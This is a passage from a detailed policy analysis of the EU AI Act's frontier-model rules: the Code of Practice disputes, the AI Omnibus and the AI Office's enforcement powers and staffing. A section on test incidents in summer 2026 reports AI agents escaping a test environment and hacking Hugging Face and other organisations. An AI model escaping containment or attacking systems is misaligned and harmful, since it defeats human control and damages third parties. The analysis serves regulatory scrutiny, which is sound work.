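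This argument fails because the AI Act includes the requirement about capabilities in its definition of the risk as well as in its rule for classifying models. The comparison with platforms doesn't support the argument either. Hacker and colleagues point out that the Digital Services Act lists the risks that platforms must address, including negative effects on fundamental rights, while the AI Act defines risk conceptually and ties it to high-impact capabilities.

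A better version of the argument starts from the Commission's power to also designate a model because of its impact, using criteria that include how widely people use it. If a provider had to assess only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, a model designated for its reach might have few or none to assess. A court would be reluctant to read one article in a way that makes part of another pointless. The problem does not arise for models that enter the class through the computing threshold.

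Finally, the negotiators cited the EU Court of Justice's judgment in case C-355/10, *Parliament v Council*, under which the essential rules on a subject belong in the basic legislation and the legislature may not delegate them. A rule on which risks the most powerful developers must assess is plausibly essential.

However, in that case the Court annulled a Council decision, whereas the Code is voluntary and changes no legal duty. The third draft stated that gaps in the Code did not release providers from their responsibility to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Samwald and colleagues wrote into the final version that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. If Article 55 covers large-scale discrimination, a company that ignored this risk would have breached the Act even if it had followed the draft perfectly.

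The difference between the Code and the law is smaller in practice. The Commission treats the Code as an adequate way to show compliance, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* (2025) said regulators would assume signatories were complying with the Act. A company therefore has little reason to pay for tests the Code does not call for, and the AI Office has little reason to begin with the risks the Code leaves out. Although the Code could not narrow the law, it could narrow what companies test and what the regulator checks. The negotiators were right to worry about that, even though the case they cited is a poor example of it.

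They received no legal answer at the time. A Commission spokesperson told Meyer that the Commission would reply in due course and would not take a position until the final draft. Schaake said that the experts looked forward to discussing the suggestions. Benifei had already met AI Office staff and thought there was room for improvement. He suspected American pressure and warned that concessions would never satisfy the Trump administration. The experts had published the draft a month after JD Vance's speech in Paris, but the timing alone is weak evidence of such pressure, and their reading of Article 3(65) is defensible whether or not there was any.

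### The letters from civil society and scientists

That spring, rights groups took up the negotiators' argument in *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), also addressed to Virkkunen. The signatories included the children's rights organisation 5Rights, the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe. Pour Demain and The Future Society also signed, although both are AI safety groups, whose main concerns were already on the mandatory list.

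Their letter is most useful on the practical effects. As the draft confirms, outside assessors would examine only the risks that the provider had identified, so a company that left out discrimination would also keep it out of the independent assessment. The groups also feared that responsibility would shift to companies building products on a model, the same objection campaigners had made to the French, German and Italian proposal in 2023. Their warning that developers could withhold information from those companies about risks the developers had not selected was less convincing, because a different article requires developers to describe their models' capabilities and limitations to downstream companies, whichever systemic risks they select.

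The experts had defended the draft partly by arguing that it followed safety frameworks many companies already used. The groups replied that only one of the frameworks the experts cited made a meaningful attempt to address human rights and child abuse material, and that Meta's and Google's left out bias and discrimination. If the Code only copied existing practice, it would change little where that practice was weakest. The groups also cited the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence, which calls biased outputs and abusive images well-established harms. That is a good reason to regulate these harms, but it does not show that they are specific to the most advanced models.

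By June, the Code's defenders also had to protect it from companies that wanted it weakened. On 25 June more than 40 signatories, including the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote to Ursula von der Leyen in a letter summarised in CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice*. They criticised the March draft for making assessments of fundamental rights optional, but they called the Code as a whole proportionate and carefully crafted, and estimated that most of the obligations would apply to between five and fifteen companies. Catelijne Muller, who signed as president of the Dutch organisation ALLAI, compared safety rules to the brakes on a car in ALLAI's *Open Letter* (2025).

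The signatories made three demands:

- Outside experts should have to test models with systemic risk, because a company in a hurry to release a product is a poor judge of its own safeguards.
- The Code should have a procedure for regular updates, and a faster one for imminent large-scale threats.
- The AI Office's safety unit should grow to 100 staff, and the wider team working on the Act to 200.

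On 9 July, the day before the Code was published, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers* that MEPs from several parties had also protested, in written questions to the Commission. The MEPs objected to the "last-minute removal" of public transparency and to weaker provisions on assessing and mitigating risk.

### What the final Code kept

The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025. On the disputed points it compares with the March draft as follows.

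| | Third draft (March 2025) | Final Code (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Risks that every signatory must assess | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; loss of control | The same four |
| Risks to rights, democracy and society | The provider adds those it can reasonably foresee, if they are specific to high-impact capabilities | The provider must list possible risks of these types, analyse them and decide which are systemic |
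| Outside evaluation before release | Required from November 2025, except for models derived from, or similarly safe to, an earlier one | Required, except for similarly safe models or where the provider finds no qualified evaluator |
| Publication | Frameworks and model reports, or summaries of the reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Summaries of both, on the same condition |
| First report of a serious incident | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure and 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches |

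The most important change concerns risks to rights. Under the March draft, a company could say that it had foreseen none, but the final Code requires it to look for them. Under Measure 2.1, every signatory must list the risks that could stem from its model and be systemic, working from the types in an appendix. These types follow the Act's definition and so include risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. The signatory must then examine the nature and sources of the risks and decide which are systemic, taking into account what it knows about similar models and past incidents. The AI Office can ask how it reached its conclusion.

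Even so, the negotiators did not get the requirement they had asked for, that providers assess and mitigate risks to rights and democracy. A provider can still consider discrimination, conclude that it is not specific to advanced capabilities and stop there, which it cannot do with biological weapons.

The experts also kept to their narrow reading of the law. In their closing statement, which accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they repeated that a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and asked the Commission to say so clearly in its enforcement priorities. They also worried about how many companies the chapter would cover. They had written it for about 5 to 15 providers, but estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass the computing threshold within a few years. A demanding procedure is easier to justify for a handful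 of large developers than for hundreds of models, so their narrow reading also protected the chapter from the charge that it overburdens smaller firms.

The scientists' demand for outside testing largely succeeded. The Center for AI Safety describes the rule as applying when a model poses greater risk than those already on the EU market. The encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the exemption for "similarly safe" models is narrow because a provider must compare its model with one already shown to comply with the Code, and it usually has enough information to do that only for its own models. The exemption therefore mainly helps a company that releases a modest update. The exemption for providers that cannot find a qualified evaluator is more worrying, because few organisations can do this work and a company in a hurry may not search very hard.

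The Code does not include the update procedure. The experts asked the Commission to present one together with the Code, with a review about every two years and emergency changes in exceptional cases. They also backed the scientists' staffing figures, but only the Commission could act on those.

The MEPs were right that public transparency had shrunk, but "removal" was too strong. Under the second draft, signatories had to publish their frameworks and model reports, with sensitive passages blacked out. The main retreat had come in March, when the third draft limited this to cases where publication was necessary to assess or reduce risk. The final Code kept that condition, and signatories now have to publish only summaries. The AI Office still receives the full documents, but outside researchers and journalists can check much less and depend on the provider to judge what the public needs to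 know.

The final Code weakened incident reporting least. The law firm BCLP lists the same two-day and five-day deadlines that the experts proposed in March. The Code also toughened one provision, on whether companies follow their own frameworks. The third draft had dropped a separate check on this and required only an assessment of whether they were likely to do so over the following year. The final Code also requires companies to record each past failure to follow the framework and the reasons for it.

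### Who accepted the result, and who signed

On 16 July Benifei and Michael McNamara, who co-chair Parliament's monitoring group on the Act, accepted the Code as a "compromise that retains core protections", according to MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act’s code of practice* (2025). They acknowledged the lobbying and geopolitical pressure on the drafters. CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* (2025) reports that they nonetheless thought the text balanced industry's concerns against civil society's demands on transparency, risk monitoring and fundamental rights. They supported the Code on condition that providers sign and apply all of it, and that the AI Office monitor them and act when necessary.

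Benifei had signed the March letter, so his approval suggests he saw the new identification procedure as a real concession. Timing was another reason to accept the Code. The duties would begin on 2 August, and without a Code companies would have had to work out for themselves what Article 55 meant, which would have given them a strong argument for delay.

Euronews reported that 26 companies had signed by 1 August. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) currently lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha also signed, although they reportedly lobbied against binding duties in 2023. Many of the others are too small to train the most advanced models, so the safety chapter may never apply to them.

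Meta and the large Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. They cannot rely on the Code to show compliance, so they have to persuade the Commission that they have covered every systemic risk in Article 3(65).

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, and so promised to look for risks to fundamental rights. Its chatbot Grok has since produced intimate images of people without their consent, at scale on the social network X. Hacker and colleagues cite this as a nearly perfect example of systemic risk from combining a model with a large platform. Civil society groups had asked the Commission to name this harm in the Code. But less advanced models can also make such images, so on the experts' reading of the Act, xAI could examine the risk and still conclude that it was not systemic.

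## Did the simplification law weaken the frontier rules?

In early July 2025, while the Commission was finishing the Code of Practice, more than 40 chief executives of European companies, including the head of Mistral AI, asked it to pause the AI Act for two years. They wanted the pause to cover the rules for high-risk systems, due to apply from August 2026, and those for general-purpose models, due to apply within weeks. If the EU had agreed, no developer would have had to meet the frontier rules before August 2027.

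The duties on models began on schedule on 2 August 2025, and Mistral signed the Code. By September Draghi was asking to halt only the high-risk provisions, and the Commission largely granted that narrower request in the AI Omnibus it proposed two months later. Rights groups still saw the Omnibus as a retreat from the whole Act. Some of their criticism is justified, but most of it concerns provisions outside the frontier rules.

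### The Commission's case for delay

The European Commission published its proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, on 19 November 2025. Its consultations had found that member states were late in naming the authorities that would supervise high-risk systems and the bodies that would certify them. The technical standards meant to show companies how to comply were also missing. The Commission argued that applying the high-risk duties anyway would raise costs and slow innovation, and proposed to start them only when standards or other guidance became available.

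These reasons don't apply to the frontier rules. The Commission supervises the most capable models itself, so it doesn't have to wait for national authorities. The Code of Practice already tells developers in detail how to comply, as the missing standards were meant to do for makers of high-risk systems. A company could still argue that the frontier rules are too burdensome.

The proposal also included many smaller changes. In the most disputed one, the Commission wanted to delete the registration duty in Article 49(2) of the Act. Under that article, a company that sells AI for a sensitive use, such as recruitment, must register the system in an EU database even if the company concludes that the system is not high-risk. Deleting the duty would have let companies exempt themselves from the high-risk rules without any public record.

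The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, though it published a working paper on the likely effects, in which it estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million. It called the amendments "technical in nature" and said there were no policy options worth comparing. Parliament and the Council soon showed that there were such options by replacing the Commission's movable start date with fixed dates and refusing to delete the registration duty.

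The proposal's main assurance was that its changes would not lower the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, since they left the substantive requirements for AI systems alone. That fairly describes most of the proposal, but it leaves out the effect of delaying those requirements. For example, a requirement to check hiring software for bias does not protect job applicants until it applies.

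### How Parliament voted

Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that MEPs wanted clear dates for the high-risk rules, lighter duties for products that other EU laws already cover, and a ban on "nudifier" systems, which produce intimate images of people without their consent. Parliament's negotiators reached a deal with the Council early on 7 May. On 2 June the two responsible committees approved it by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026).

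The final vote was much less one-sided, with 423 in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. The European Parliament's official record, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), dates it to Tuesday 16 June, although The Brussels Times put it on a Monday. The Council approved the text on 29 June, and the law took effect on 27 July.

Most of the abstentions came from the right. The European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) accounted for 62 of them and the further-right Patriots for Europe for 51, together almost two-thirds, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Before the vote, the ECR had tabled several amendments and the Patriots had tabled a motion to reject the deal, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament to vote on Tuesday on simplifying EU rules*.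 Only 68 MEPs had voted against Parliament's own text or abstained in March, which suggests that much of the right supported that text and was disappointed by the compromise with the Council.

Thirty-one of the Left's 41 voting members opposed the deal, while most Greens voted for it. The Social Democrats and Renew each had 11 abstentions, and Electron Libre's *AI Omnibus* reports that the French delegations in both groups largely abstained.

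Most of the 174 abstentions came from two groups on the right, many of whose members had apparently backed Parliament's own simplification in March. The abstentions are therefore poor evidence that MEPs were worried about weaker safeguards.

### What the adopted text changes

As adopted, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) makes 43 numbered amendments to the AI Act. Only one changes the chapter on general-purpose models.

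| Part of the Act | Main changes | Direct effect on the frontier rules |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems | Later start dates, thinner registration, machinery moved to its own law, narrower definition of a safety component | None |
| Banned practices | New ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None, though it covers a harm that the Code does not name as a mandatory risk |
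| Supervision of AI systems | The AI Office becomes the only supervisor of many systems built on general-purpose models | None on the duties, but a stronger regulator for many of the same companies |
| General-purpose models | The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice by a binding act | Slight |

The largest changes concern high-risk systems. The duties for listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit, now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028, a year late. Some effects of the delay will last because the Act exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 can stay on sale for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. If it is intended for public authorities,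 its provider has until August 2030 to comply.

Companies that exempt a system from the high-risk category must still register, but they no longer have to summarise their reasons or list the countries where they sell it. Most of the Act's requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2028. It must also identify where other product laws protect people equally well, so that companies can skip the matching duty in the AI Act.

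Under the amended Act, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can no longer request records directly from companies. They must ask the authority that supervises the AI system, which then obtains the records for them. They can still ask companies directly where other laws give them that power.

Some of the amendments make the Act stricter. From 2 December 2026 it bans AI systems intended to produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers a general system, such as a chatbot, if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make it produce such material and the provider has not added adequate safeguards. The fine for breaking one of the Act's bans can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). That is more than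 twice the maximum fine under the frontier rules.

The ban deals directly with the harm Grok caused. xAI will have to prevent such images whether or not it considers the risk systemic. The simplification law has thus closed a gap that civil society groups had failed to close in the Code.

#### More power for the AI Office

The Act already gave the AI Office a role in supervising AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model. The Omnibus makes the Office the only supervisor of these systems, and extends this to cases where the system and model come from different companies in the same corporate group. It also puts the Office in charge of supervising AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some fields, including critical infrastructure, policing, border control and the courts.

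OpenAI, for example, will deal with the AI Office over both ChatGPT and the GPT models, while a Dutch start-up that builds hiring software on another company's model will still deal with a Dutch authority.

The AI Office also gains strong powers over these systems. It can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. It can accept commitments from the company and make them binding. If the company does not cooperate, the AI Office can impose penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

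Parliament and the Council did not add these powers to the articles on investigating models. If the AI Office suspects that a developer has tested a model badly, it must still rely on requests for information, its own evaluations and access to the model. But the Omnibus requires only that inspectors use their findings for the purposes of the AI Act, which includes the frontier rules. On this wording, the AI Office could also use documents it finds while inspecting a chatbot to investigate the model behind it.

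#### The duties of model providers

Lawyers who read the new law early concluded that it left model providers' duties almost untouched. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies not to treat it as a general pause, since the duties for general-purpose models continued to apply as planned. The adopted text supports this reading. It does not amend:

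- the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65)
- the rules in Articles 51 to 55 on which models count as having systemic risk and what their providers must do
- the Commission's powers in Articles 91 to 93 to demand information, evaluate models and request corrective measures
- the fines for model providers in Article 101
- the start date for the duties, or the deadline of August 2027 for models already on the market in August 2025

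The exception is Article 56(6), on codes of practice. Originally the Commission could approve a code by an implementing act, a binding measure that would have given the code general validity across the EU. The Omnibus removes this power, on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect and do not need such approval. The Commission must still assess whether a code covers the duties in the Act and publish its conclusion. Developers can still rely on a code that passes.

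This is a small but real loss for the Code's defenders. General validity might have given the Code more weight against developers that have not signed it, such as Meta. But the Commission can still set common rules under Article 56(9) if it finds a code inadequate, and Article 55 binds those developers whether or not they sign.

Two amendments outside that chapter also affect model developers. One allows them to use sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity, to detect and correct bias in their models when no other data will do, but explicitly does not oblige them to look for bias. The other tightens an existing requirement that companies supplying an AI model for a high-risk system agree in writing what information and technical access the system's provider will get. The Omnibus adds a fine for suppliers that fail to do this.

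### What the defenders campaigned against

Rights groups began their campaign before the Commission had proposed any changes to the AI Act. On 9 July 2025, while the chief executives' request was pending, 43 organisations and nine individuals wrote to three members of the Commission. Their letter, EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), opposed any attempt to delay or reopen the Act. They cited a recent law that had weakened companies' sustainability duties, which the Commission had also presented as simplification, and argued that even "targeted changes" could grow once negotiations began.

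The letter covered the frontier rules only by implication. It did not mention systemic risk or the testing of advanced models, and it cited the Code of Practice as an example of a process that industry had influenced too much. But a pause in the whole Act would have delayed the duties on model developers, which began three weeks later, so opposing a pause also meant defending the frontier rules. The Future Society, an AI safety organisation, was among the signatories.

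The groups also criticised the argument about missing standards, writing that companies dominated the committees drafting them and were mainly responsible for the delay. If that is right, industry was asking for relief from a problem it had helped to create. But that would not by itself justify applying the duties without the standards, because a small company with no seat on those committees would have faced the same uncertainty.

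After November the campaign concentrated on high-risk systems. Access Now and others fought the proposed deletion of the registration duty in Article 49(2). That duty is unrelated to frontier models, since it concerns how a company classifies a product by its use. Parliament and the Council both kept the duty, which was the campaign's clearest success. It is still weaker than the original rule because the database no longer includes the company's reasons, so a journalist or an equality body can see that a firm has exempted its recruitment software but not why.

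On 15 April 2026, as negotiations between Parliament and the Council were about to start, 41 organisations sent both institutions another letter, also published by EDRi. They made four main complaints:

- The Commission had gone beyond technical changes without an impact assessment or a proper consultation.
- Companies would have to enter less information in the database.
- Rights bodies would find it harder to obtain documents.
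- Parliament's changes for regulated products would weaken protection, especially in medical AI.

They asked the institutions to reject the Omnibus altogether. The letter contains nothing on general-purpose models, systemic risk or the Code.

None of the main AI safety organisations signed it, not even The Future Society, which had signed the year before. The most likely explanation is that the frontier rules were no longer in danger. But their absence is only weak evidence of this, because BEUC, which had strong reasons to care about high-risk systems, did not sign in April either.

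The organisations influenced the details more than their call for rejection suggests. The final law removes only machinery from the Act's direct scope. Medical devices stay under the Act, although the Commission may limit particular duties where medical law gives equal protection. Lawmakers did not change their position on rights bodies' access to documents. EDRi then urged Parliament and the Council to reject the deal. Rejection would have let the high-risk duties start on 2 August with many of the standards and authorities still missing. EDRi's call, too, concerned the frontier rules only as part of the Act.

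### Did simplification sacrifice frontier safeguards?

The simplification law, the Omnibus, did not weaken the frontier rules as written. Developers of the most capable models have the same duties as before, with the same dates and maximum fines. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that the Commission gained its powers to enforce those duties six days after the Omnibus took effect. The chief executives had asked for a pause that covered models, but got one only for high-risk systems.

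BEUC's remark that the proposal benefited almost only large technology companies also needs qualifying. Those companies gain from the delay because many of them sell tools for recruitment, education and credit. But they also face a stronger European supervisor and a new ban, and the simplified paperwork is for small and medium-sized firms and slightly larger ones.

Defending the deal in Parliament, co-rapporteur Arba Kokalari said it was "pressing the pause button on the AI Act", according to The Brussels Times, and mentioned the later deadlines and the end of duplicate rules for machinery. The other rapporteur, Michael McNamara, stressed the "outright ban on AI nudification apps", which would apply before the end of the year. Kokalari's phrase is misleading if people take it to mean the whole Act, because the deal delays only the high-risk rules and, briefly, the labelling of AI-generated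 content. McNamara had promised to simplify the Act without weakening its core safeguards, and he kept that promise for frontier models. Whether he kept it for high-risk systems depends on whether a 16-month delay counts as weakening a safeguard. It does for people who will apply for jobs or loans in that time, since they won't have the protection.

Some critics think the Omnibus changed too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU gained time without fixing its excessive demands on high-risk systems. Like the rights groups, she focuses on high-risk systems, but she wants lighter rules for them.

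The law's indirect effects are harder to dismiss, and the most serious comes from the combination of the Omnibus and the Code. The experts who drafted the Code left discrimination off the list of mandatory risks partly because they thought the rest of the AI Act dealt with it better. It does so mainly through the high-risk rules, which now start in December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, a developer may conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model, and a company that builds recruitment software on that model does not have to meet the Act's requirements on bias. Existing equality and data protection laws still apply to employers, but they do not require the same checks before a product goes on sale. The delay therefore weakens the argument for the Code's narrow list, even though neither the Omnibus nor the Code amended Article 55.

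The delay also removes some commercial pressure on model developers. A company that must prove its high-risk system is accurate and robust needs to know how the underlying model behaves, so it has a strong reason to demand that information from the developer. Postponing the high-risk duties weakens that reason but does not eliminate it, because the Act has required developers since August 2025 to inform the companies that build on their models.

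The AI Office may also have less time for frontier models. The Commission estimated that it would need 53 full-time equivalent staff for the new tasks in its proposal, including 15 whom it could move from other work. If some of those 15 now examine models, expertise will shift from enforcing the frontier rules to supervising chatbots and platforms. The final law requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office, but subject to the normal budget procedure, so it does not guarantee any posts.

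Deadlines could make this worse. When a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a system, the AI Office has four months to decide whether to act and, if it won't, to explain why. Checking a developer's risk assessment has no similar deadline, and a busy regulator tends to put work with a due date first. The investigations may also help, since staff who investigate ChatGPT or Grok will learn about the models behind them. Which effect is larger depends on how many people the AI Office can hire.

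The Omnibus sends companies a less clear signal than its critics suggest. The EU postponed the high-risk duties only weeks before most of them would have applied, so firms that had prepared on time gained nothing over those that had waited. A model developer might conclude from this that pressure works. But lawmakers rejected the Commission's movable start date, and The Legal 500 advises companies not to plan on a further extension. The EU also refused to pause model developers' own duties while American officials and European executives were pressing for lighter rules.

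The precedent matters more, because the Omnibus will not be the last law of its kind. By June 2026 the Commission had published ten packages to simplify EU law and scheduled more, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Plenary round-up* (2026). The Commission is also reviewing its digital laws as a whole. With the AI Omnibus, the EU amended the AI Act in eight months without an impact assessment, and a later proposal could use the same route to change Article 55.

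The June vote suggests that such a proposal would have a chance. The European People's Party, the ECR and the Patriots cast 320 of the 654 votes, seven short of half. With a few allies, they could pass a deeper cut without the Social Democrats, Renew or the Greens. It is uncertain whether they would agree on one for frontier models. In 2023, MEPs from both the People's Party and the ECR signed the call for rules on foundation models, and Axel Voss of the People's Party protested two years later because he thought the Code was narrowing those rules.

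## Can the AI Office enforce the frontier rules?

The AI Omnibus left the frontier rules almost intact, but they protect people only if a regulator can check whether companies follow them. The AI Office has had the legal power to do so since 2 August 2026. By early December it had asked developers two rounds of safety questions, but the Commission had not announced any compulsory model tests, orders to change a model, or fines.

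### From a question to a fine

The AI Office normally begins with a request for information under Article 91 of the Act. According to a legal guide on Mondaq, each request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline.

The AI Office headed its first requests "Simple request for information", as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Despite the mild heading, the Commission can fine a model provider for ignoring a request about its model, according to the guide on Mondaq. By contrast, a company may decline a "simple" request about an AI system.

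If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, the Act's body of 60 independent experts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted two weeks before the powers began, sets out the details. The Commission can ask for access to the source code, the computers that host the model, and the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. It can demand as much access as the provider's own employees have, and it can make the provider switch off logging so that the company cannot see which tests the Commission runs.

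If the Commission appoints outside experts to test a model, it must consider whether they have had contracts with any model provider over at least the previous 12 months. The Code of Practice also makes most providers use outside evaluators, so the organisations most experienced in testing frontier models may be the ones whose independence the Commission has most reason to question.

Before the Commission asks a provider to reduce a risk or take a model off the market under Article 93, the AI Office can invite the provider to a structured dialogue. If the provider offers commitments in that dialogue, the Commission can make them legally binding.

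The last step is a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Below that threshold the limit is €15 million, so smaller companies could be fined a larger share of their turnover, up to 15% for a company with a turnover of €100 million.

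A large developer fined 3% of its annual turnover would lose about eleven days of sales. A company that expects to lose more than that by postponing a model might prefer to risk the fine. The power to keep a model off the European market is a more serious threat, but using it would also hurt European companies that have built products on the model.

Fining a provider takes time because the Commission must first send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after an infringement ends. Each new step in the investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time in court. Developers replace their models within months, so a long case could end after the model is no longer available.

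The regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens a case if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests at first sight that a provider has broken the law. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. But the Commission adopted the regulation under two articles of the Act that let it set procedures for evaluations and fines. A provider facing such an order would probably argue in court that only Parliament and the Council can grant such a strong power.

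### The test incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing two of its models, hundreds of agents running on them escaped from the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) calls it the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company's live systems. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had hacked into three organisations during tests, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026).

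The July attack combined cyber offence and loss of control, two of the four risks that the Code requires providers to assess. It came days before the Commission's powers took effect. The European Digital SME Alliance complained that Europe had responded with "silence".

Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* argues that the agents were pursuing goals people had set, and that the engineers had built barriers too weak to contain them. This fairly corrects talk of rebellious machines, but it strengthens the case for supervision, because containing a model during a test is the developer's job and two of the best-resourced developers in the world had failed at it within weeks of each other.

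The incidents also gave the AI Office an awkward first case, because lawyers dispute whether the Act covers tests before a model's release. The answer may determine whether the Commission could fine anyone over the incidents.

### The July letter

Shortly before the powers began, researchers and civil society organisations wrote to Ursula von der Leyen and Henna Virkkunen, asking the Commission to make full use of its powers over models with systemic risk. SaferAI helped organise the letter. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and several MEPs, according to CERNAI, a University of Pavia centre whose director also signed. Bengio had helped draft the Code, so he had a personal interest in seeing it enforced.

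Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quotes the signatories' call for the Commission to act "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the regime would lose credibility if the Commission never imposed penalties when they were justified, but they did not ask for immediate fines.

Chloé Touzet, SaferAI's policy lead, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the demand on record before the first decisions so that nobody could dismiss it as criticism after they were made. She thought the AI Office should concentrate on the few providers of the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. It could start with cyber risks, but should not neglect biological weapons or loss of control just because no "warning shot" had drawn attention to them.

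Her argument about timing is plausible. Testing and security cost money, and a developer decides how much to spend partly by watching what happens to others that spend less. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* similarly notes that providers are watching whether the AI Office treats requests for information as routine or saves them for exceptional cases. If the regulator is lenient at first, companies will set their budgets on the assumption that it will stay lenient, and stricter enforcement later will look arbitrary to them.

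The AI Office prefers to begin with compliance dialogues, which it expected to intensify after August, according to its published guidance as summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*. This makes sense because engineers may speak more freely to a regulator that is not building a case against their employer, and a hasty decision that the EU courts annul would influence enforcement for years. The signatories asked for penalties only where appropriate, so they and the AI Office disagree mainly about when dialogue has stopped working.

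### How many people does the AI Office have?

Published figures for the AI Office's staff differ, partly because they count different things.

| Date | Where the figure comes from | Whole office | Specialised units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before August 2026 | Virkkunen's reply to an MEP | More than 140 | Over 40 in AI safety |
| 28 July 2026 | Stan | Not given | 36 in the evaluation unit |
| 30 July 2026 | A Commission official, quoted by Soares | 145 | 38 in AI safety, 34 in regulation and compliance |
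| 6 October 2026 | AFP | About 125 | Not given |

Pisonero Hernández reports Virkkunen's reply in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, and The New Indian Express carried the AFP report. None of these sources explains the gap between the staff counts of 145 and 125. The office may have lost people over the summer, or AFP may have left out temporary staff or unfilled posts. The total matters less than it seems, because several of the office's six teams have other work, such as promoting the use of AI.

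The figures for the AI safety unit are more consistent, ranging from 36 to just over 40 if Stan's "evaluation unit" is the same team. Virkkunen said most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Adding the 34 people in regulation and compliance gives about 72 who could work on model providers. That is an upper estimate, because the compliance team also has to deal with AI systems. Touzet counted only about 35 people working on enforcement.

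The Commission has also asked for 38 more posts. A Commission document quoted by Soares only proposes these posts, and they depend on the EU budget for 2027, though McNeil describes them as a new team that was about to start monitoring AI companies. They are probably not meant for frontier models, because the number matches the Commission's estimate for its new tasks under the AI Omnibus (53 staff, less the 15 it could move from other work), and those tasks were mostly supervising chatbots and AI in large platforms.

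The AI safety organisation Pour Demain recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare. The AI Office's two relevant units have 72 people, less than half that number. Even if all 38 new posts went to those units, they would be 50 people short. Pour Demain has an interest in a high number, but scientists also requested 100 safety staff in June 2025, more than double the current number of such staff.

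The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, is a limited benchmark for the AI Office's staffing. It cannot fine developers or remove their models from sale, so its researchers can concentrate on tests. The AI Office needs people who can run the same tests and lawyers who can defend the results in court, so a team of the same size would do less testing.

The AI Office does have help. The Scientific Panel advises it, and Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, has joined as lead scientific adviser. The EU's cybersecurity agency supports the European Commission department that the office belongs to. The Commission has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for downstream companies that want to report a model provider. An employee who describes a skipped safety test could save the office months of work. But Lawfare notes that very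 few outside evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. The team that enforces the Digital Services Act also started with more staff than the AI Office and years of experience in EU competition cases.

Touzet's advice to concentrate on a few developers makes sense because about 40 specialists can seriously examine five companies, but not the hundreds of models that may soon pass the computing threshold.

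### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. The guide on Mondaq gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, and Mätzler is closer to the companies that received the requests.

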